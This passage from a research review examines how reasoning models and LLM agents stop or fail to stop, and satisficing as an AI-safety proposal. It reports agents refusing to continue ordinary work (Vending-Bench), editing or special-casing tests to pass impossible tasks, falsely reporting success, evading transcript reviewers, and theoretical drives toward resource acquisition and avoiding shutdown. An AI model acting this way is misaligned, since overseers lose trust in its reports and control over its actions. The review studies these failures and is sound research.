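Experiments that impose a limit give better evidence, because the questions stay the same. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) limited reasoning on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what someone knows or believes. With a limit of 1,500 reasoning tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 0.706, higher than with unlimited reasoning or none. The best limit depended on the model and the test. On one test, it was 1,000 tokens for Qwen-8B and 2,000 for the larger Qwen-32B, but on another it was 1,000 for the larger model too. As with restarts, choosing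 a good cutoff requires knowing a lot about the problems in advance.

### Stopping the reasoning from outside

A fixed limit is the same for every problem. Early-exit methods instead monitor the reasoning and stop it when it appears sufficient for an answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes their common design. At checkpoints, a verifier estimates whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. If the estimate satisfies the stopping rule, the method inserts the closing marker and the model answers.

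The methods differ mainly in the evidence they use. DEER looks for words such as "Wait", which often come just before a model revisits its earlier reasoning. At these points it obtains a trial answer and stops the reasoning if the model assigned that answer a high enough probability. Dynasor obtains trial answers at fixed intervals and, in the version that *TERMINATOR* (2026) used for comparison, stops when eight in a row agree. Thought Calibration uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The method in *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) has the model assess whether its reasoning is sufficient.

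These methods all satisfice, with a level of confidence or agreement as the aspiration level. They save no computation on problems where the model never reaches that level. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a method that can also give up. It either commits to the current answer or abstains when the problem looks unsolvable within the full budget. This combines satisficing with discouragement, as in Ackerman's experiments, where people could submit an answer or opt out.

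Stopping at a confidence threshold works well only if the model's confidence is accurate. *When Is Thinking Enough?* cites a finding by Mei and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models are overconfident, especially about wrong answers, and that the overconfidence grows with longer reasoning. An answer with the same stated confidence is then less likely to be correct after 20,000 tokens than after 2,000, so the threshold has to rise over time to keep accuracy constant. People solving puzzles usually do the opposite and accept answers with less confidence the longer they have worked.

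Trial answers also use tokens, which is what Hansen and Zilberstein's cost of checking refers to here. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping* counts these tokens in its evaluation, and the self-assessment method skips any check that comes too soon after the last. Counting only the reasoning that a method cuts would overstate how many tokens it saves.

Savings can also disappear when a model keeps reasoning after its reasoning phase has ended. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) examines models that do this in their responses after an early-exit method has inserted &lt;/think&gt;, the marker that closes the phase.

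Few of the methods come with a guarantee. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* reports that, of the four stopping rules just described, Thought Calibration has a statistical bound on the risk of stopping early and DEER has none.

### How much effort to allow

Many commercial models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort, and studies that vary this setting have found different effects on performance. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96 at the same settings. Nearly all the improvement in both models came from the change from no reasoning to low effort. The Claude models in the same study solved between 2 and 6 mazes at every setting.

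More effort can also coincide with worse results. *FrontierCS* (2025) tested GPT-5 Thinking on open-ended programming problems with no known best solution. Its score rose from low to medium effort, then fell from 15.3 at medium to 12.6 at high. The model made only three attempts per problem, so part of that drop could be due to chance.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, found that the effect of more reasoning depended on the model's generation. The test was specified in advance and used 66 tasks held out from development. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but this was expensive. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored low. A limit on reasoning that suited an older model may therefore be too tight for a newer one.

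### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim about how reasoning models stop comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks one at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be left with someone else's agent unless her own is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

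Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models reasoned more on larger puzzles until accuracy was about to collapse, and then they reasoned less, mostly while still far below their limits. This decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit on how far their thinking scales with problem difficulty.

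They also compared these models with versions that did not reason first, giving both the same total number of tokens and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On easy puzzles, many short attempts did at least as well as long reasoning. Long reasoning did better on medium-sized puzzles, which resemble the program that needs 100 seconds every time, for which short runs are useless. Both approaches failed on the largest puzzles.

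Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. The most damaging was that Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds three. Giving up is the right response to an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version and pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

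Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested output length more than reasoning. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a list of moves for 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens and exceed the limit. But the models were already failing at 8 disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models stop prematurely because they misjudge how much they can write. Some of their answers included statements that they were stopping to avoid excessive length.

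Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move in a typical 8-disk attempt comes after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before length becomes a problem. Random errors at a constant rate don't explain this either. A model that made an error every 40 moves on average would solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, slightly less than half the time, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time.

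Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they answered very accurately in under 5,000 tokens. He ran few trials, and the program is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen. Shojaee and colleagues had found that including the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Both results are consistent with models that can state the method but can't carry it out over hundreds of moves.

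Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they limited River Crossing to solvable cases, the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most and used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so its effort followed the puzzle's difficulty rather than its size.

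For the Tower of Hanoi, the model gave only a few moves per request, so it never had to write a long list. It still began to fail at around 8 disks, so output length cannot fully explain the failures. The tokens used per request also declined on the largest puzzles. This is stronger evidence of reduced effort than a fall in total tokens, which could happen because an attempt that fails early makes fewer requests. But when two copies of the model took turns, they kept using many tokens and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely, so the same model can stop too soon in one setup and fail to stop in another.

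It is unclear whether the shorter reasoning counts as discouragement. If a model can estimate that it will fail, reasoning less is sensible, since more tokens would not help. But an agent that gives up for this reason should report that it has no solution, and the models in the Apple study often settled on a wrong solution they had found early. The study cannot show how often models gave up openly, because it analysed only responses in the requested format, which probably excluded answers without a list of moves.

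The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors can do much more. GPT-5.6 Sol Max produced expert-checked solutions to six of the previously unsolved problems collected by Wang and colleagues. But some newer models still reason more briefly on harder problems. Among failed attempts, the average length fell as the problems got harder, from about 79,000 tokens to 55,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 102,000 to 74,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,000 to 20,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.6 did not show a decline across all its attempts. Nobody knows how to solve most of these problems, so a shorter attempt may be the better use of tokens, although it was not for an 8-disk Tower of Hanoi.

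When a reasoning model explicitly gives up, it seems to do so late. *TopoBench* (2026) analysed 900 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at difficult spatial puzzles, using another language model to label how each one ended. The model explicitly gave up in 464 of them, after an average of 42,425 tokens and never before 22,305. Correct solutions averaged 21,801 tokens. This looks like discouragement after many failures, but the model's length limit or the difficulty of the puzzles could also explain it. Most of the attempts it gave up on ended near that limit, and harder puzzles lead both to longer reasoning and to giving up more often.

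## Language-model agents on long or impossible tasks

A reasoning model that stops at the wrong time gives a wrong answer or none. If the model can also send emails, spend money or edit files, stopping at the wrong time affects whatever it was working on. It may leave a repair half done or report a repair it never made.

### The loop and its exits

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions towards a goal. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, describe the simplest kind as a loop. The model reads the task and a record of recent events, then writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. Such a loop can end in four places:

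- The model declares the task done. This is achievement, or satisficing if the task has no definite end, and the model is its own judge.
- An outside check passes, such as a set of software tests. This is also achievement or satisficing, but the judge is whoever wrote the check.
- A budget of steps, time or money runs out. This is impatience.
- The model reports that it can't do the task. This is discouragement.

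A budget is the easiest exit to add because it needs only a counter. An outside check takes more work and is possible only when a program or a person can test the result. The other two exits depend on the model's judgement of its own situation, and a designer can leave them out.

### Stopping late, stopping early and not checking

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counts how often agents go wrong at these points in systems where several language-model agents share a task. It sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into a taxonomy called MAST, which includes five types that concern stopping.

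| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking it incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Stopping before the task is finished | 6.2% |

Together they make up just over half of all failures. Going on too long (the first two rows) was more than four times as common as quitting early. When an agent claims a success it hasn't achieved, the cause is one of the two kinds of faulty checking. For example, a system called ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but failed when someone ran it, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

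These shares come from particular systems, most of them running older models, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. Repetition can also be reasonable, such as when a website is briefly down. It becomes a stopping failure only when it is clear from earlier attempts that the next one will fail too.

More recent work has found related problems between agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that file their result before another agent has answered their request, and matches this to premature termination in MAST. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes agreeing too early and ignoring corrections among the causes of failure. A group of agents can therefore stop too soon because its members believe one another's claims that the work is done.

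One remedy is to take the decision to stop away from the model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) proposes a design in which ordinary code detects when to stop and verifies the result, while the language model only reasons about causes. This should prevent an agent from forgetting its stopping rule. But the design requires a stopping rule that code can evaluate, and an agent may find a way to satisfy that rule without doing the task.

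### A vending machine with half its money left

Backlund and Petersson built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent has no way to end the run. If it writes a message without using a tool, the program tells it to continue its mission.

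Vending-Bench tested each model five times on running a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once, for five hours. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and many of these began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the model assumed the goods had already arrived and told a helper program to put them in the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods weren't due until later that day. The model could have solved the problem by checking again the next morning, which would have cost only the $2 daily fee.

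In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead misread the rules, took ten days without sales to mean that the business had failed, and announced that it was closing it. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime, then refused each time it was reminded to continue. By its own count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Gemini 1.5 Pro similarly wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money.

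Other runs failed by repetition. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing that it was moving on to the next day instead of requesting this in the format the program required. Nothing happened, but it kept doing this for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. An agent that revised its beliefs as in the example of the five attempts would have given up on this method almost at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery once, too early, and decided that the supplier had kept its money. It then sent a more extreme demand every day, even though the goods had arrived, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay.

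A full memory does not explain these collapses. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its history reached that limit. Across the nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the memory filled up. Versions of GPT-4o mini with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one.

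In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after declaring at message 245 that its business had failed. It did nothing useful for hundreds of messages, but around message 1,081 it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again, succeeded and made some sales. The repeated reminders had kept it active until it found evidence against its belief, roughly as Seligman's team did with helpless dogs by dragging them over the barrier. If the agent had been able to end the run at message 245, it would have stopped because of a false conclusion.

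These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and five runs of each are too few to estimate how often a model fails. The benchmark has since become harder. According to *AutoVend* (2026), its second version covers a simulated year, and another version has several agents compete, each with its own machine.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Giving up was a mistake in the vending machine task, because its problems were solvable, but it is correct on the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). *ImpossibleBench* takes programming tasks and their tests from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench (short competition problems) and SWE-bench (real faults in open-source software). It then uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task.

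In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value. If a function should return 2 for some input, the test might require 3. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second one contradicts it, so the function would have to return both 2 and 3 for the same input. To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the original correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and removed any task where either passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. They did not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because that benchmark has no standard solutions.

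Agents had instructions to follow the written task and not to change the tests, so any agent that passed had disobeyed. An agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

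The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. For a test that required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any string. Other solutions detected the test and returned whatever it expected, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call.

In the loop's terms, these runs end by achievement because the outside check passes, although the goal is impossible and the agent has proof of this. Even Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agent would drop a goal it knew to be impossible.

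### An accepted way to give up

Zhong and colleagues first tried to reduce cheating by changing the agent's instructions. The loosest version was to implement the function and pass all the tests. The strictest was to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to pass. On the short problems, the strictest version cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated a third of the time. On the SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions made much less difference.

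The agent could not follow those instructions to stop, because the program running it required a fixed number of turns. After each failed submission, the program reported which tests had failed and allowed another try, up to ten in all. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run at once by submitting the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention". The table shows GPT-5's results on conflicting tests.

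| Tasks | Instructions | Could the agent end the run by flagging? | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Loosest | No | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | Strictest | No | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Looser | No | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Strict | No | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Strict | Yes | 9% |

With the exit, o3's rate fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on half of these tasks, improved much less.

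The result makes sense because an agent with no accepted way to report failure could only keep failing until its budget ran out or find some way to make the tests pass. Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent was in a similar position, since its only way out was a false belief that it had succeeded. An agent that can report failure has a third option, and a person can learn from the report that the tests are wrong. An accepted way to report failure is therefore a safety measure as well as a convenience, because it removes one of the reasons to fake success.

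Part of the drop could have other causes. Runs that end early leave the model less time to cheat, though this effect is probably small, since allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models only from 33% to 38%. The new instruction may also have been a further hint that the task could be faulty. An experimenter could test this by giving the same hint without the exit. The weak effect on Claude Opus 4.1 shows that an exit helps only if the model uses it.

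An agent may also use an exit on tasks it could have solved. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss on the original, solvable tasks as relatively small. If 50 of 1,000 tasks were impossible and the exit led the agent to flag 2% of the solvable ones needlessly, then at GPT-5's cheating rates it would prevent about 22 cheats and cause 19 needless flags. The exit is worthwhile if a hidden cheat does more harm than an unnecessary human review, which it usually will.

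Cheating is also hard to detect afterwards. Claude models that reviewed the transcripts for Zhong and colleagues detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case the reviewing model accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that its code was for "backward compatibility". Hiding the tests from the agent reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agent then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the agent from editing them and preserved its performance on ordinary tasks, but it could still cheat by the other methods.

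### Signs of trouble inside the model

An agent that cheats after repeated failures looks rather like a person who cheats in an exam that is going badly. In 2026, two groups looked inside language models for something that corresponds to the pressure such a person feels.

As a language model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. They can then measure how strongly the model represents the concept at a given moment. They can also add or subtract the direction, which is called steering, and see how the model's behaviour changes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. The direction for an emotion was the average activation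 over its stories minus the average over all the emotions.

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of work by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes a programming task with an impossible time limit. Activation along the model's "desperate" direction was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It fell once the shortcut had passed. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening this direction made the model cheat more, while strengthening the "calm" direction made it cheat less. In some cases, the model's text still read as composed and methodical despite the added desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

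In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the concept of a task going badly. Three smaller models wrote stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, that went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words. As a check, they told the models that a repair had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The signal for this concept rose with N, levelling off at about ten failures, but did not rise with M.

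They then recorded the model Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench. In runs that ended in cheating, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the total size of the activations over the ten turns before the cheat. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over the same stretch. After the cheat, the signal fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks. It stayed high to the end in the runs without cheating.

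However, the signal only weakly distinguishes cheating runs from honest ones. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run shows the larger rise 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No fixed level works as a warning, because 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

Steering gave stronger evidence that the signal helps cause the behaviour. On one impossible task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the signal had the following effects.

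| Amount subtracted, relative to the size of the activations | Cheating rate | Replies to a rejection that point out the contradictory tests, in honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the lowest of these doses, the model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other. When it did not cheat, it kept submitting honest repairs until it reached the submission limit. The steering had made it more persistent, like the zebrafish given ketamine, and its runs ended by impatience. The task called for it to stop and report the contradiction, which it still didn't do.

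At the highest dose, the cheating disappeared because the model no longer registered its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after reading that it had failed. False reports of success thus replaced cheating. Ordinary testing would miss this, because at the same dose the model solved the solvable version of the task every time.

The comparison with desperation is less clear. Subtracting 0.25 along the "desperate" direction reduced cheating to 64%, a smaller reduction than the task signal produced. But subtracting nostalgia, which should be irrelevant, also reduced it, though only to 83%. Part of any such effect may therefore come simply from disturbing the model, although a random direction had no effect.

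The other two models behaved differently. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal also rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench, and steering changed the cheating rate in both directions, but steering had no effect on a business task whose instructions didn't say clearly whether copying a competitor's work was allowed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, although subtracting it still reduced cheating on a second kind of task. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that the steering doses that worked were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so the signal probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

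Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on the impossible versions of harder tasks, but found more on those of easier tasks. This result is evidence against a simple account in which difficulty leads to despair and despair to cheating. They suggest that an agent has to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it. Pressure may therefore make an agent more willing to cheat without making it able to.

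In 2026, agents under test also pursued goals beyond their authorised scope. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that agents are most likely to do this late in long runs on tasks they keep failing. That is a reasonable guess, but their own experiments tested only three fairly small models on a few tasks.

### Termination as an event or a decision

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that computing lacks a good way to describe the end of an agent's work. Operating systems organise computation into processes, which are running programs with their own share of memory and processor time. A process can end itself, or the system can end it for exceeding a limit. Foster describes termination as "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed", since the concept of a process doesn't include a goal or what continuing would be worth.

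Foster wants agents to have budgets as well as limits. A limit, such as one gigabyte of memory, is the same whatever the process is for, but an agent can reason about a budget and use more of it on a valuable goal than on a minor one. An agent running short should simplify its approach, accept a lower quality or ask for more, which amounts to satisficing with a falling aspiration level. Ending an agent can also destroy what it has learned and its unfinished plans, so Foster argues that the system should be able to save these and weigh their value before it stops the agent.

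Much of this has precedents. Programmers of BDI agents wrote rules for dropping goals decades ago, and Hansen and Zilberstein calculated when a program should stop improving its answer. Foster acknowledges that specialised systems have dealt with such problems before, but argues that agents make them general. When an agent invents its plan as it goes, its designer has no list of steps from which to work out a stopping point. Foster also asks when an agent's goal is satisfied and when the agent should abandon it, but leaves both questions open.

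The vending-machine runs are a reason to keep fixed limits even for agents that manage their own budgets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated stopping as a decision, but decided wrongly because it had misread the rules and the state of its business. In o3-mini's worst run, only the cap on messages ended the repetition. An agent's own judgement can improve on a fixed limit when it understands its situation, but a limit outside its control still works when the agent is mistaken.

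## An AI told to get only enough: satisficing as a safety proposal

A fixed limit protects people only while the agent can't control it, and a capable enough AI might find a way around it. Some researchers have therefore tried to make AI safer by changing its goal. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible never has a reason to stop, but one told to make a fixed number seems to have nothing left to do once it has made them.

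### Counting the paperclips again

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the second AI might not stop either. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors may be faulty or its memories false. If it always does whatever makes success most probable, it will keep checking.

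Suppose the machine has finished, and the chance that it made the right number is 0.99. A recount detects nine errors in ten, and the machine corrects any error it detects. One recount therefore raises the chance of success to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.999.

| Recounts so far | Chance that the number is right | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 |
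| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.000009 |

After n recounts the chance is 1 − 10^−(n+2), which never reaches 1. Each recount raises the chance by a tenth as much as the one before, but stopping doesn't raise it at all, so the machine keeps recounting.

Recounting is harmless in itself, but better checking requires better instruments, more computers and protection against anyone who might interfere, so the machine has a reason to acquire all of these without limit. Bostrom called this "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, suggests researching how to ask for ten paperclips without committing the universe to tiny improvements in the odds of success.

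The machine behaves this way because it has no other goal, so recounting has no opportunity cost. If each recount meant giving up a thousandth of the goal's value, the machine would stop after the first, since the second adds only 0.0009. If it meant giving up a billionth, the machine would stop after the seventh. But a loss counts only if it affects what the machine is trying to achieve, so people's need for the steel and electricity it uses doesn't count unless the designer includes it.

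### Deadlines and fatigue

A deadline can also end the recounting. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at noon today, nothing the machine does after noon can make success more likely. But before noon, it still has the same reasons to gather resources.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a broader version of this idea, in which people give an AI tasks that it can finish once and for all, within limits on space, time and effort. Its example is painting all the cars on Earth pink. A limit on effort would cover what a deadline misses, but only if designers can define effort so that the AI can't evade the limit, for instance by getting others to do the work.

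Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, proposed a limit modelled on people, which he called goal fatigue. To stay with one goal, an agent has to suppress its others. Muraven wants this suppression to weaken the longer it lasts, even if the current goal is going well and nothing around the agent has changed. Eventually the agent may switch to a less important goal. In an invented example, making paperclips has a priority of 10 and a rival goal has a priority of 4, which rises by 1 for every hour the agent suppresses it. After six hours the two priorities are equal, and the agent is about to switch, however many paperclips it has made.

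This is a form of impatience. It only suspends the goal, which can return once the agent has held it back for long enough, and a fast machine could do a great deal in six hours. Muraven would also let rewards or the importance of a goal temporarily override the fatigue, which makes the protection weakest for the goals an AI pursues most strongly. He described the proposal in words, without formal details. Part of its benefit comes from giving the agent several goals, because each recount then keeps it from pursuing another goal.

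### Drastic plans also pass

Satisficing is another way to end the recounting. If the designer tells the machine that a success probability of at least 0.9995 is enough, it stops after two recounts.

The threshold does not restrict how the machine makes the paperclips. Suppose it could buy wire and run an ordinary factory, with a 0.995 chance of success, or seize a steelworks and its power supply, with a 0.9999 chance. Both plans meet a threshold of 0.99, but only the seizure meets a threshold of 0.999. Raising the threshold can therefore make the machine more dangerous.

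With the lower threshold, a satisficer of Simon's kind takes the first plan it finds that meets it, so its safety depends on the order in which it considers plans. This hardly mattered for the house seller, who could only accept or refuse an offer, but a capable AI invents its own options. The coding agents that cheated on impossible tasks met a threshold this way, by passing every test with methods their instructions ruled out.

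### Why stay a satisficer?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficing AI might not remain a satisficer. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and his satisficer needs only an expected utility that reaches a set level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

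Suppose this agent can rewrite its own program. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Therefore

E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U],

except in special cases, such as when others punish maximisers. Whatever plan would bring the satisficer to its level, a maximiser would do at least as well. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, turning into a maximiser is the easier way to reach the level. A satisficer that can't change its own code could build a maximiser as a helper, and commenters on the post pointed out that the helper might carry on after the satisficer was content.

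The argument shows only that becoming a maximiser is one acceptable option for a satisficer, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title. If the agent's expected utility has already reached the required level, remaining a satisficer is also acceptable, and a satisficer has no preference between acceptable options.

A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can reach its level only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, whose level is an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2, or 9, which is enough.

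Sally's problem arises because she judges each decision separately. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the first prize, expect 9 and remain a satisficer. In this example, the only strategy that reaches the level is also the best one. Where several reach it, she could choose among them by some other rule.

Other commenters objected to how Armstrong had defined a satisficer. His agent cares about min(E[paperclips], 9), which caps the average at nine. A different agent could care about E[min(paperclips, 9)], which caps the number of paperclips before taking the average. The two agents would treat some gambles differently. A 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, and otherwise none, has an average of 10, so it would satisfy Armstrong's agent. The other agent values this gamble at almost nothing and would much rather make nine paperclips. It therefore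 has good reason not to become an ordinary maximiser, which would take the gamble. But it can always raise its expected score slightly by checking again that it has made nine, so, like Bostrom's machine, it has a reason to keep recounting.

The discussion also covered a rule that an agent, once it reached the level, must never let its expected utility fall below it again. An agent could follow this rule by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the level, because its estimate cannot fall if it receives no new information. The agent would stop, but it would no longer notice if something went wrong.

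All these cases depend on how the agent chooses among options that are good enough, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. Armstrong returned to this problem in 2015. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists his March post "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", followed within days by two more on how one might define and create a safer satisficer. His original argument remains part of the debate, and a February 2026 post on how AI models could come to have open-ended goals links to it.

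### Keeping options open

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself may tend to gather resources or avoid being switched off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result of this kind for many decision rules.

They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. The character can go left and die at once, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent, in some order. There are six possible orders, two for each value that death can have. The table shows how likely the agent is to stay alive.

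| Rule | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Take the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Favour better outcomes without always taking the best (Boltzmann choice) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.67 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

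The averages agree because each outcome has each value equally often over the six orders. A rule that depends only on the values must therefore choose each outcome a third of the time on average, and two of the three outcomes require the agent to stay alive.

The general theorem applies when a large set of outcomes B contains n copies of a smaller set A, where a copy is A with some outcomes swapped for others. Of all the ways to rearrange any goal's values among the outcomes, at least n times as many make the agent favour B as make it favour A. For the satisficer in the table, two of the six orders favour staying alive, none favours death, and four make the two equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli describe this tendency to favour larger sets as seeking power, because an agent can usually reach more outcomes if it has more resources or hasn't been switched off.

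The theorem counts goals, so its importance for a real AI depends on where that AI's goal comes from. Designers choose goals deliberately rather than at random, and they may succeed in choosing one of the minority that favour switching off. The theorem also covers only rules that can be redirected by changing the goal, so it doesn't apply to a program that always goes left whatever its goal.

Another exception is Simon's satisficer, which takes the first passing outcome it finds, while the one in the theorem picks at random among all that pass. If Simon's satisficer always considers death first and its level is 3, it will die in four of the six orders, because death is worth 10 or 5 in those. A designer who controls which outcomes it considers first can therefore reverse the tendency.

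Turner and Tadepalli also point out that choosing a random outcome is different from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent must be competent to reach most outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and treasure, an early learning program called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing its reward can't get it to go anywhere else. A program that explores well can learn to reach whichever room pays best, and most possible rewards favour leaving the first room. They speculate that better training methods will make the tendency stronger, though they analysed the game semi-formally and did not run an experiment.

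### Quantilizers

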